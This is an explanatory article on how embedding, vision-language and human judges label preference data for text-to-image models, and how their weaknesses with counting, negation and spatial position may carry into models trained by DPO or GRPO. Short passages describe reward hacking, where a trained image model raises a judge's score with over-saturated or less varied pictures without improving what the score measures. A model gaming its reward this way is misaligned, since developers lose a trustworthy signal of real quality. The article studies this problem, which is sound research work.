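# How Embedding, Generative and Human Judges Pass Their Biases into Models Trained on Preferences

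## Three kinds of judge and how their verdicts become training labels

A generative model that draws images, captions photographs or writes text first learns from a large set of examples. Preference training comes late in the process. Developers have a judge rate the model's outputs, record which ones it rates higher, and adjust the model to produce more like them. The judge supplies the label, and the model that learns from it is the student. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better.

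The judge can be a person, but people are slow and cost money, and preference datasets run to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so developers often use another model instead. Some of these automatic judges are contrastive encoders, which turn an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Others are generative models, which take in the image and the text together and answer a question about them. The choice of judge matters because a label records which image won but not why, so the training data doesn't distinguish the judge's oversights from its good decisions.

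Much of the research concerns text-to-image models. A single label has to reflect both how well an image shows what the prompt asked for (prompt adherence) and how good it looks.

### Encoders that compare vectors

The best-known contrastive encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a single vector, and the image and text are compared only through these vectors.

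In one training step the program draws a batch of N image-text pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder turns every image into a vector, the text encoder turns every caption into a vector of the same length, and the program rescales all of them to length one. It then multiplies every image vector with every caption vector. For vectors of length one this dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The result is an N × N table. The N cells on the diagonal belong to the true pairs and the other N² − N cells to mismatches. For image i the loss is

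−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

where xᵢ is the vector of the image, yᵢ that of its own caption, and t a scale that the model learns; the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. In effect each image poses a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options. The program computes the same quantity the other way round, with each caption choosing among the images, then averages the two and shifts both encoders a little in the direction that lowers the total.

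Radford and colleagues chose this objective because it made training more efficient. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise standard image classes three times more slowly than a crude baseline that predicted only which words occur. Switching the baseline to the contrastive task improved efficiency another fourfold. The encoders therefore learn which text, as a whole, goes with which image, without having to reproduce its wording.

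SigLIP, a later encoder from Google DeepMind, changes only the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces one choice among thousands with a separate yes-or-no decision for each cell of the table (does this text belong to this image?). Training with either loss assumes that a caption written for one image does not fit any other image in the batch, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect.

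Once the encoder is trained, the cosine can serve directly as a verdict. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a measure of caption quality. The method encodes the image and the candidate caption, takes the cosine, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5, because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to about 0.4. On a set of caption pairs that people had already compared, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption the majority preferred 80.7% of the time, matching or beating older measures that needed human-written reference captions. It handled about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. An encoder used this way is an embedding judge, which scores by cosine alone and has not been trained on anyone's preferences. Developers soon used the same score to rate generated images against their prompts, although such encoders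 do poorly with number, negation and position.

### Models that answer a question

A vision-language model generates text in reply to an image and a written question. Unlike CLIP, it processes both in one network, so it can relate words in the question to particular parts of the image before producing a score. Developers get verdicts from such a model in three formats.

The simplest verdict is a rating. In *MINOS* (2025), for instance, the prompt for judging generated images calls for a short analysis and then a score from 1 to 5. Ratings are easy to collect, one output at a time, but a five-point scale is coarse, so two quite different images may both get a 4.

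In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives both outputs and names the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which set out both rating and comparison for text, notes that ratings can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but their number grows with the square of the number of candidates, and ten candidates already make 45 pairs.

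The remaining format scores an image from the model's output probabilities rather than the text it writes. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn the prompt into a question of the form "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no." Their score, VQAScore, is the probability that the model answers "Yes". The score is continuous, so ties are very rare, and it requires no training on preferences. *DEPICT* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' exact wording for one part of its score. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use "Is this a good image of: ...?" instead. This small difference in wording probably matters, since "show" limits the question to prompt adherence, while "good" also covers everything else that makes an image good.

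### Human choices and the scorers fitted to them

People usually give their verdicts by choosing. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which a user types a prompt, gets two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Their training set holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected choices that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had already made on a Discord server, where they picked one image from several to request refined versions.

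*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators instead, with between 9 and 19 judging each pair. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They then chose between images based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed rule for weighing these criteria, so each choice is a judgment of the whole image.

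To turn clicks into a score, researchers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden quality r and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal qualities give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the formula means training a scoring network to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. The probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt would change nothing.

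A network fitted in this way is a preference-tuned scorer. One example is PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, which starts from a large CLIP model and keeps its architecture, where two encoders each produce a vector and the score is based on the product of the two. Training compares the two images' scores using a formula algebraically equivalent to Bradley and Terry's, and treats a tie as an even split. Training took under an hour on eight graphics processors. On held-out choices, the tuned scorer agreed with users 70.5% of the time, against 60.8% for the same CLIP model untuned and 56.8% for random guessing. Human annotators who had not written the prompts agreed with users 68.0% of the time, which gives some idea of how much of a preference is known only to the person who wrote the prompt.

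Wu and colleagues' Human Preference Score makes the point even more simply, because its formula is still 100 times a cosine from CLIP's two encoders. The architecture stayed put and the source of the labels changed. Ma and colleagues made the other move and kept human labels but replaced the encoder with a vision-language model, topped by a small network that outputs a score. (Their scorer outputs a mean and a spread in place of one number, to soften the effect of pairs on which annotators erred or disagreed.) Architecture and source of labels are therefore separate variables:

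| | No training on preferences | Fine-tuned on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | CLIP or SigLIP as embedding judge | PickScore, HPS, HPSv2 |
| Vision-language model | VQAScore and other "yes" probabilities | HPSv3 |

A comparison between CLIP and HPSv3 changes both variables at once and cannot tell which of them made the difference.

### One pair of images, several labels

Suppose a text-to-image model receives the prompt "four stop signs" and returns two images. Image A shows four signs in flat grey light, badly framed. Image B is striking, with crisp red signs against a stormy sky, but it shows five. This example and all the scores that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The prompt is close to a real test item, "a photo of four stop signs." Su and colleagues print samples for that item from generators trained on different scorers, and only the generator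 trained on their own scorer drew four signs.

An embedding judge might give A a cosine similarity of 0.31 and B 0.33, so the label is "B preferred". Both images are full of stop signs, so both lie near the text, and B's cleaner signs could bring it slightly nearer. With other images, the small gap could just as easily be reversed, and we can't tell from the scores whether the count affected them.

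A generative judge that counts correctly might give "yes" a probability of 0.85 for A and 0.30 for B, which produces the label "A preferred". If asked instead to rate each image from 1 to 5, the same model might give A a 4 for accuracy and B a 4 for looks, and the tie would leave no pair to train on. A model that miscounts five signs as four could compare the images only on looks, so it would prefer B.

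If fifteen people judge the same pair, someone who wants a poster takes B without counting, and someone who checks the prompt takes A. If eleven choose B and four choose A, the majority label is "B preferred". A scorer fitted to many pairs with that split would give B a lead of about 1, since 11/15 and σ(1) are both about 73%. Ma and colleagues would probably have excluded this pair, because they trained only on pairs where confidence among annotators exceeded 95%. Such filtering removes noise, but it also removes some of the pairs in which beauty and accuracy favour different images.

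A simple rule can also score images in place of a judge. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts objects with a detector and computes the score as 1 − |drawn − requested| / requested. Image A scores 1 and image B scores 0.75, regardless of the weather shown.

### What the label does to the student

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The model generates n images for a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues found that raters preferred PickScore's selections to those of untuned CLIP 71.3% of the time. In the stop-sign case, the embedding judge would pick B and the generative judge would pick A. A judge's mistake reaches the user immediately but doesn't affect later images, because the model doesn't change. Even a good judge can't pick an image with four signs if none of the n images has four.

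Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does change the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of training on feedback, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is normally the student as it stood before preference training. For any given reward r, they show, the best possible student π satisfies

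r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y) is the probability that the student produces output y and π₀(y) the probability under the reference model. Substitute this into Bradley and Terry's formula and the prompt term cancels, since only differences count. What remains is a loss that needs the student, the reference and a stack of preference pairs, with no separate reward model:

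−log σ( β log [ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β log [ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

Here w is the preferred output and l the rejected one. Each update makes w more probable and l less so, and a pair has more weight when the student's current ranking contradicts the label. When training starts, the student and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight. The label doesn't include the judge's margin, so a pair that an embedding judge decided by 0.02 starts with the same weight as one that it decided by 0.2.

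DPO needs pairs, which a judge that outputs scores can supply. When Liu and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, they took the highest-scoring image in a group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Training on the embedding judge's label makes the student more likely to draw B and less likely to draw A. B differs from A in light, framing and number of signs, and a single pair doesn't show which difference led to the verdict. Over thousands of pairs, the student picks up the features that win consistently. If striking images keep winning and the number of signs isn't consistently related to the outcome, the student mainly learns to make striking images. If images with surplus signs win more often than not, it learns to draw too many. The generative judge's label, "A preferred", also has a side effect, because it rewards A's grey light along with the correct number of signs.

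Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use fixed pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced it. Liu and colleagues applied it to flow-matching image models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), this was the first successful application to visual generation. These models normally follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set. Liu and colleagues added randomness to the path so that the student could try different ones, and they cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10 to save time.

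For each prompt the student draws a group of images and the judge scores them all. The advantage of an image is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how an output compares with its peers for the same prompt. Add two more invented images to the stop-sign case and the arithmetic looks like this:

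| Image | Cosine | Advantage | P("yes") | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dull, four signs | 0.31 | 0 | 0.85 | +1.44 |
| B: striking, five signs | 0.33 | +1.41 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| C: blurred, four signs | 0.29 | −1.41 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| D: dull, six signs | 0.31 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.03 |

The embedding judge's scores span 0.04 and the generative judge's span 0.60, but both push the student about equally hard after normalisation, because the division removes the difference in scale. It also removes any sign that the embedding judge could barely tell the images apart. The embedding judge's scores push the student neither towards nor away from the two dull images, though one has four signs and the other has six. The generative judge's scores favour both images with four signs, even the blurred one.

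Both DPO and the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues use include the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is partly meant to limit reward hacking, in which the student raises the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up but the pictures lost their variety.

### Does an error in the label become an error in the student?

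Students move towards what their judges reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one image model on different rewards. The copy trained on a human-preference score drifted towards vivid, over-saturated pictures and got worse at showing the right objects. The copy trained on an object detector's score drew simple scenes centred on the objects. Labels that contain a correct count also appear able to teach counting. Liu and colleagues used their rule-based reward to raise a student's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, positions and colours, though the reward came from the same detection procedure that GenEval uses for grading.

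The effect of a judge's blind spot, a property on which its choices are at or near chance, is less clear. Su and colleagues hold that a scorer unable to count or place objects will struggle to tell whether an image matches its prompt, and they treat visual understanding as a prerequisite for guiding a student well. On that view, the embedding judge's verdict for five signs trains the student to miscount, and a training run contains thousands of such verdicts. But a judge that chooses at random with respect to number will favour the right count about as often as the wrong one, so its votes may cancel out and leave the student's counting unchanged. The student's trouble with four stop signs would then come from its original training and would persist under a better judge that did nothing to correct it. An inherited blind spot in the strict sense is a weakness that the judge's labels caused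 and that a better judge's labels would have prevented, so a student's failure to draw four signs is not enough to establish one.

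## What contrastive encoders misjudge: number, negation and position

A student model can inherit only the errors in its labels, so it matters which errors an embedding judge makes. Researchers have tested contrastive encoders for years, often for image search, and their results show fairly well which preference pairs such a judge would get wrong.

### What encoders judge well

Contrastive encoders became judges because they can usually tell what an image is of. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) reports that ViT-B/32, a small standard version of CLIP, finds the right class for 63% of photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the right breed for 87% of photographs of cats and dogs, without special training for either task. Newer encoders are also good at matching whole scenes to captions. In *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026), encoders searched 5,000 photographs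 for the one that matched a caption. The largest model tested from SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, had the right photograph among its first five results 78% of the time.

Encoders also do well on individual objects and colours. Su and colleagues paired each image with a true caption and a false one that added an object or attribute the image lacked. CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 89.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, recoloured objects in photographs red, yellow, green or blue. Four CLIP-type models chose the caption with the right colour from four options every time. An embedding judge should therefore label most pairs correctly when one image leaves out the dog the prompt asks for, or shows a green mug instead of a red one.

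Most of these tests vary the caption for a fixed image, while a judge compares two images for a fixed prompt. Some captions lie closer than others to almost every image, which can raise or lower scores on caption tests far from chance. That advantage cancels out when both images are compared with the same prompt. Two studies from late 2026 tested negation and position using one prompt and two images, so their results better indicate what a judge would do.

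### Number

The usual counting test is CountBench, by Paiss and colleagues. They searched a public collection of web images for captions that spell out a number from two to ten, used an object detector to check that the number matched the image, and then reviewed the remaining images by hand. The benchmark has 540 images, 60 for each number.

One test image came with the caption "three purebred chihuahuas running on the beach". The test adds eight captions that differ only in the number, so that the nine together run from "two" to "ten", and takes the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image as the encoder's answer. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Across the test images, CLIP ViT-B/32 was right 31.7% of the time and BASIC, another contrastive encoder, 18.0%. *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication, measured 27.5% for the same CLIP model.

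CLIP's wrong answers were often close. Its answers missed the true number by 1.53 on average, compared with about 3 for guesses spread evenly over the nine numbers and 2.2 for answering "six" every time. The cosine therefore reflects rough quantity, which is enough to tell two dogs from nine. Nine dogs fill more of the frame, each dog is smaller, and the whole picture looks like a pack. Four dogs and five dogs hardly differ in these ways, so telling them apart requires counting.

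This helps to explain why CLIP did much better, scoring 82.6%, when Su and colleagues turned CountBench into pairs of one true caption and one false one. The two results are compatible, because to choose correctly among nine captions an encoder has to rank the true one above all eight false ones. If those comparisons were independent and each succeeded 82.6% of the time, all eight would succeed only 22% of the time. The pairs may also be easy, since only 22% of them differ by one if the false number can be any of the other eight.

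The same CLIP model scored 57.8% on counting questions from CVBench, a collection of questions about visual detail, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop probably has several causes. Paiss and colleagues note that many CountBench images with high counts show simple, flat arrangements of objects rather than real scenes. The true captions also came with the images on the web, so an encoder's web training data may have included some of them.

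The same weakness appears, less neatly, in image searches, where the caption stays fixed. When Paiss and colleagues used CLIP to search for images of a given number of objects, requests for more than three often returned images with arbitrary numbers of objects, and several different requests returned the same images. One result for "nine hearts" showed eleven hearts and a printed figure 9. A judge that can match an image to a caption by a printed numeral is a poor check on whether a generator produces the right number of objects.

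Encoders can learn to count better. Paiss and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 200,000 images, each paired with its true caption and a copy of that caption with a wrong number, and its CountBench score rose to 75.9%. With only 2,000 such images, *CountCLIP* never scored above 28.9%. An off-the-shelf CLIP judge has had no such training. All of these scores are for CLIP and BASIC, and newer encoders may count better.

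A CLIP judge is most likely to mislabel a pair when the number of objects in the two images differs by one, as with the four and five stop signs in the earlier example. It would probably label the pair correctly if one image had one sign and the other had four. As generators improve, more pairs are likely to have such small differences, so the judge's labels may become less informative about number just when the student needs finer corrections.

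### Negation

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples covering photographs, video and chest X-rays. For each photograph, they listed objects it contained and objects it lacked but that often appear in such scenes. From these lists they made four captions, one true and three false, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They had a language model vary the wording. A caption can state that an object is present, that one is absent, or both, as in "This image includes A but not B."

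*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) includes a question whose true caption is "A car is not included in this image." CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image", although the photograph contains a racket. This mistake is typical. On photographs from one standard collection, Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption affirmed something, but only 3% of the time, far worse than guessing, when it only denied something. CLIP's embedding of a caption that mentions a racket lies close to its embedding of a picture of a racket, and adding the word "no" moves the caption's embedding very little.

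Pokhrel and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and ran a control in which they swapped in unrelated photographs. CLIP got 6.8% of the denial questions right with the correct photographs and 17.6% with the unrelated ones. The correct photographs made its answers worse because they contained the objects that the false captions denied.

Larger and newer encoders still misjudge negation. Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP in three sizes, along with SigLIP and another recent encoder, and none of the larger or newer models improved on the baseline. Kim and colleagues found much the same with SigLIP 2. They also built COCO-Confusion, a test that is closer to a judge's work. It pairs a request such as "a car is present but no traffic light" with a gallery of photographs that all show a car, only some of them with a traffic light. The encoder ranks the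 photographs by cosine similarity to the request. It scores 100 if every photograph without a traffic light comes first, while a random order scores roughly the percentage of such photographs in the gallery.

These are their scores for unmodified encoders, in percent. The first column comes from ordinary searches without negation.

| Encoder | Right photograph in first five of 5,000 | NegBench questions on COCO (chance 25) | COCO-Confusion, two objects |
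|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.3 | 24.4 | 63.2 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 73.2 | 30.2 | 62.0 |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 70.9 | 31.5 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 62.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 73.2 | 27.1 | 61.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 77.1 | 25.2 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 78.0 | 23.9 | 61.5 |

The best encoder for ordinary search scores lowest on the negation questions. No encoder in the table matches OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-B/32, which scores about 39%. The CLIP models in the table share its design but were trained on a different, public dataset. The problem extends to video, where the largest SigLIP 2 model gets 28.9% of the questions right.

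SigLIP 2's score of 61.5 in the last column doesn't show by itself whether the model ignores the traffic light or ranks photographs with one higher, because a gallery can hold unequal numbers of the two kinds of photograph. Kim and colleagues only cap each kind at 50. Their printed example suggests that the model ranks photographs with a traffic light higher, since all five of its top results in the search for a car without a traffic light contained one.

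Ordinary searches partly hide the weakness. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that NegBench counts only one photograph as correct for each search, even when others fit the request. By that standard, CLIP's top result was right 24% of the time. The paper also reports a check by a vision-language model, which judged that 47% of the top images fitted the scene and 40% both fitted the scene and lacked the excluded object. So when CLIP found a suitable scene, the excluded object was absent about 85% of the time. But an encoder that ignored the word "no" would also often return an image without the object, because most photographs don't contain any given object. For preference labels, the relevant case is a pair in which one image does contain the excluded object, and there the object's rarity in other photographs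 doesn't help the encoder.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested something close to this with 10,000 pairs of images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. One image in each pair contained a certain object and the other did not. Adding negation to the captions lowered search success on these images by up to 23 percentage points, compared with around 7 points for standard CLIP models on COCO. The largest drop came from NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to be more sensitive to how captions are put together.

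Checking separately for the excluded object helps a great deal. Kim and colleagues subtract the excluded object's score from the requested object's, which takes the largest SigLIP 2 model from 23.9% to 81.0% on the COCO questions without retraining. Pokhrel and colleagues reach 84.8% with a similar method and a slightly smaller SigLIP 2. The encoders can evidently detect the traffic light, but a plain cosine with the whole prompt makes poor use of that ability.

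Given the prompt "a kitchen with no toaster", an embedding judge is liable to prefer an image of a kitchen that has one. Random errors in telling four signs from five may cancel out, but a consistent bias towards images with the unwanted toaster would not. The evidence for this bias is strongest in caption tests, and it is uncertain how strong the bias is when a judge compares two generated images.

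### Position

Kamath and colleagues took their own photographs for What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, because a mug is nearly always on a table in existing collections, and an encoder could guess the answer from where objects usually appear. They used a tripod and moved only the objects. The 820 photographs form 205 sets of four. Some sets show an object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair, and others show one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another.

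A test item is a photograph of, say, a mug under a table, with four captions that differ only in the words "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". People got every item right in a sample of 100. Guessing gives 25%, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.0%, and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model got both photographs right in an opposing pair, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. For the sets with tables and chairs, guessing would get both right 6.3% of the time, and the smaller CLIP did so 0.5% of the time. A score below chance would be expected if the encoder tends to choose the same caption for both photographs.

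*Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten encoders, including three SigLIP 2 models, on these photographs. It reversed the 2023 test so that two photographs of the same objects competed for one caption, which is the same kind of choice a judge makes with a preference pair. The encoders distinguished left from right correctly 50.2% of the time on average. They did better at distinguishing on from under, with scores from 50.5% to 72.8% depending on the encoder.

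The better results for "on" and "under" don't necessarily mean that encoders can detect vertical position. A mug under a table has different surroundings from a mug on top of it, with legs around it and a surface overhead. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou similarly argue that the words bring in cues about support and gravity as well as height. They also tested above against below on everyday COCO photographs, where every wrong candidate contained the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The best encoder got 52.7% of these comparisons right, and the best result for left against right was the same. When the encoders had to pick the one correct photograph from 21, they were right about 5% of the time on either axis, about the same as guessing.

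Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested the encoders on each What'sUp photograph and its mirror image, which swaps left and right but leaves the objects and setting the same. One encoder, DFN-B, had a mild preference for unflipped photographs, almost regardless of the caption. It ranked the original photograph above its mirror image 63.1% of the time when given the correct caption and 62.1% of the time when given the opposite one. Once they allowed for such preferences, all ten encoders were at chance.

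If the prompt is "a dog to the left of a sofa" and the two images differ mainly in which side the dog is on, an embedding judge's label carries almost no information about position. The judge will choose based on which dog looks better, which composition is more usual, or something as irrelevant as its preference in the mirror test. Labels should be somewhat more accurate for pairs that contrast "on" with "under", at least with some encoders. Even the best of the ten encoders, at 72.8% accuracy, would still mislabel more than a quarter of pairs like those in What'sUp.

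### The same words in a different order

In all three cases, the encoder matches the main nouns in the prompt but misses a small word that changes what the picture should look like. Researchers had described a more general version of the problem by 2022, when Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, a test that uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order and an image for each. CLIP scored 55.4% in the version that Su and colleagues ran, where guessing gives 50%.

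Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the pattern its usual name in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2023). A bag of words is a list of the words in a sentence with no record of their order. An encoder that worked this way would give the same vector to "a child kissing an old person" and "an old person kissing a child". According to Sammani and colleagues, who use this example, the finding is that CLIP relies heavily on which content words are present and much less on how the sentence relates them.

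Calling CLIP a bag of words exaggerates a little. Su and colleagues also tested it on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose false captions are small edits of true ones. CLIP scored 89.9% when the edit added something, 85.4% when it replaced something and 71.9% when it swapped things around. A true bag-of-words model would score 50% on the swaps, since both captions would contain the same words. CLIP evidently gets some information from word order, though far less than from the words themselves.

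Progress since CLIP has been uneven in the same way. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares SigLIP with CLIP ViT-B/32 on SugarCrepe and a similar benchmark. SigLIP is 5 to 14 percentage points better on every task about objects and their attributes. It is only 1.3 points better when the false caption changes the relation between two objects, and 1.2 points worse when the caption swaps the objects. A developer who replaced a CLIP judge with a SigLIP one could expect fewer wrong labels about what is in the picture, but about as many about how the objects relate to each other.

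## Why contrastive encoders miss these things

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these errors. Captions on the web may rarely mention number, absence or position, so the encoder would have little to learn from. The training loss may not reward learning them, because the encoder can usually match a picture to its caption from the objects alone. Or a single vector per image may be unable to hold these distinctions. All three could be true, and the evidence differs by type of error.

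### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, blame these gaps on reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what seems obvious or unimportant. Someone who sees six cats writes "a group of cats", since few readers care about the exact number. People don't caption a picture of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". "A cat left of a dog" leaves unclear whose left is meant, so people write "a cat and a dog".

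To measure the bias, they searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, for keywords such as "left of", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25". By their estimate, 1.7% of the captions state a count that matches the image, 0.1% state a position and 0.1% contain a negation, whereas the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

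Encoders trained on LAION score in roughly the same order, well above chance on number, close to chance on position and below chance on negation. The counting test gives them an advantage, though, because its images come from LAION. Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. More computing power did not improve scores on position, and the error on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but at the observed rate, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Reporting bias would lead us to expect this, because a larger sample of the same kind of caption has the same gaps.

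The study also shows that CLIP scores a negated caption as if the "not" were missing. CLIP picked the right negated caption about as often as it failed to recognise the object, and on the same images. For example, if it recognised cars 90% of the time, it would be right about "not a car" roughly 10% of the time. A shortage of negated captions in the training data could cause this, but so could a loss that gives the encoder no reason to use the word "not".

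A better test of reporting bias changes the captions and keeps the images the same. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on the same 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, from none to all. On their left-right test with What'sUp photographs, accuracy averaged 50.0% and showed no upward trend as that share rose. Models whose captions named a relation at random scored 51.0%. Rare wording therefore can't be the whole explanation for left and right, at least at this training scale, which is far smaller than LAION's.

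### What the loss rewards

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to match each image to its own caption in a batch of thousands. Suppose an image shows a dog to the left of a sofa. If no other caption in the batch mentions both a dog and a sofa, the two nouns are enough to identify the right one, and the loss on that image can fall almost to zero even if the encoder ignores the word "left". If the batch also contains the caption "a dog to the right of a sofa", an encoder that gives both captions the same score can assign the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore puts little pressure on the encoder to distinguish left from right unless the batch includes a caption like this.

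Sammani and colleagues point out that even very large batches seldom contain two captions with the same content and opposite meanings. Kamath and colleagues add that a caption that includes a count or a position usually also names the most noticeable things in the picture, which are enough to match the caption to the picture.

The text vectors are largely consistent with this explanation. In the public encoders that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured, the cosine similarity between the vectors for "left" and "right" ranged from 0.972 to 0.996. In their own models, it was still 0.987 when every caption stated a relation.

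If missing opposites are the problem, adding them to the batch should help. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested this with exact counterfactuals, which they made by mirroring a photograph and swapping only "left" and "right" in its caption. In three training runs, each image and its mirrored version were always in the same batch of 1,024, and in three others they were always in different batches. All six runs used the same 65,536 image-text pairs, so only the grouping differed. They decided beforehand that an accuracy of 70% or more on What'sUp would support the idea and 55% or less would count against it.

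The runs with twins together scored 47.1%, 48.5% and 52.9%, and those with twins apart scored 39.8%, 41.7% and 48.5%. Even the best run was only at chance level. But the image vectors contained information about position, since a simple classifier trained on them identified the correct side 70.8% of the time with twins together and 73.6% with twins apart.

The same six models were also given a four-way test on synthetic images, in which one object is to the right of, below, to the left of or above another on a plain background. Their cosine scores picked the correct position 22.1% to 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the counterfactuals made no difference. Reading position from the encoder's features for separate parts of the image raised accuracy to between 31.8% and 36.8%. The same method reaches 81% to 99% with public encoders, which were trained on far more data.

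These results count against a simple version of the explanation, in which one opposite example per image is enough. More such examples, or a much larger training set, might still work. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite earlier work in which training on swapped pairs raised left-right accuracy on another test from 49% to 56–57%. Their own attempts to retrain an existing CLIP model on 256,000 pairs were less successful. In one attempt, the model learned computer-rendered scenes almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.013, but scored 48.5% on real photographs.

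Counting seems easier to teach this way. The counting fix described earlier, which paired each caption with a copy containing the wrong number, more than doubled CLIP's score. This may be because an image of nine dogs already looks different from an image of two, so training only has to sharpen a distinction that the encoder makes roughly.

### What one vector can hold

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no training data could fully solve the problem. They ask whether cosine similarity could give the right result in every case if the encoders placed every image and text at the best available point. They assume a simplified world with no more kinds of object than the vectors have dimensions, where the kinds don't overlap and one typical image represents each.

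Let c be the vector for an image of a car and b the vector for an image of a ball. The vector for an image with both should be close to c and b and far from the vectors for all other objects. If the vectors for all objects are spread evenly in every direction, they add up to about zero, and the best vector for the combined image points in the direction of c + b.

Colour comes next. A red car should be more similar to a black car than to a ball, so colour can move the car's vector only slightly. Kang and colleagues let it move towards the text vector for the colour. With r for "red" and k for "black", a red car becomes (1 − δ)c + pr and a black ball becomes (1 − δ)b + qk, where δ is small and p and q set the size of the shift. They choose objects that are equally associated with each colour, so that p and q are the same for both. Adding the two gives

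(1 − δ)(c + b) + pr + qk

which is also the result for a black car and a red ball. The sum records two objects and two colours, but not which colour belongs to which object.

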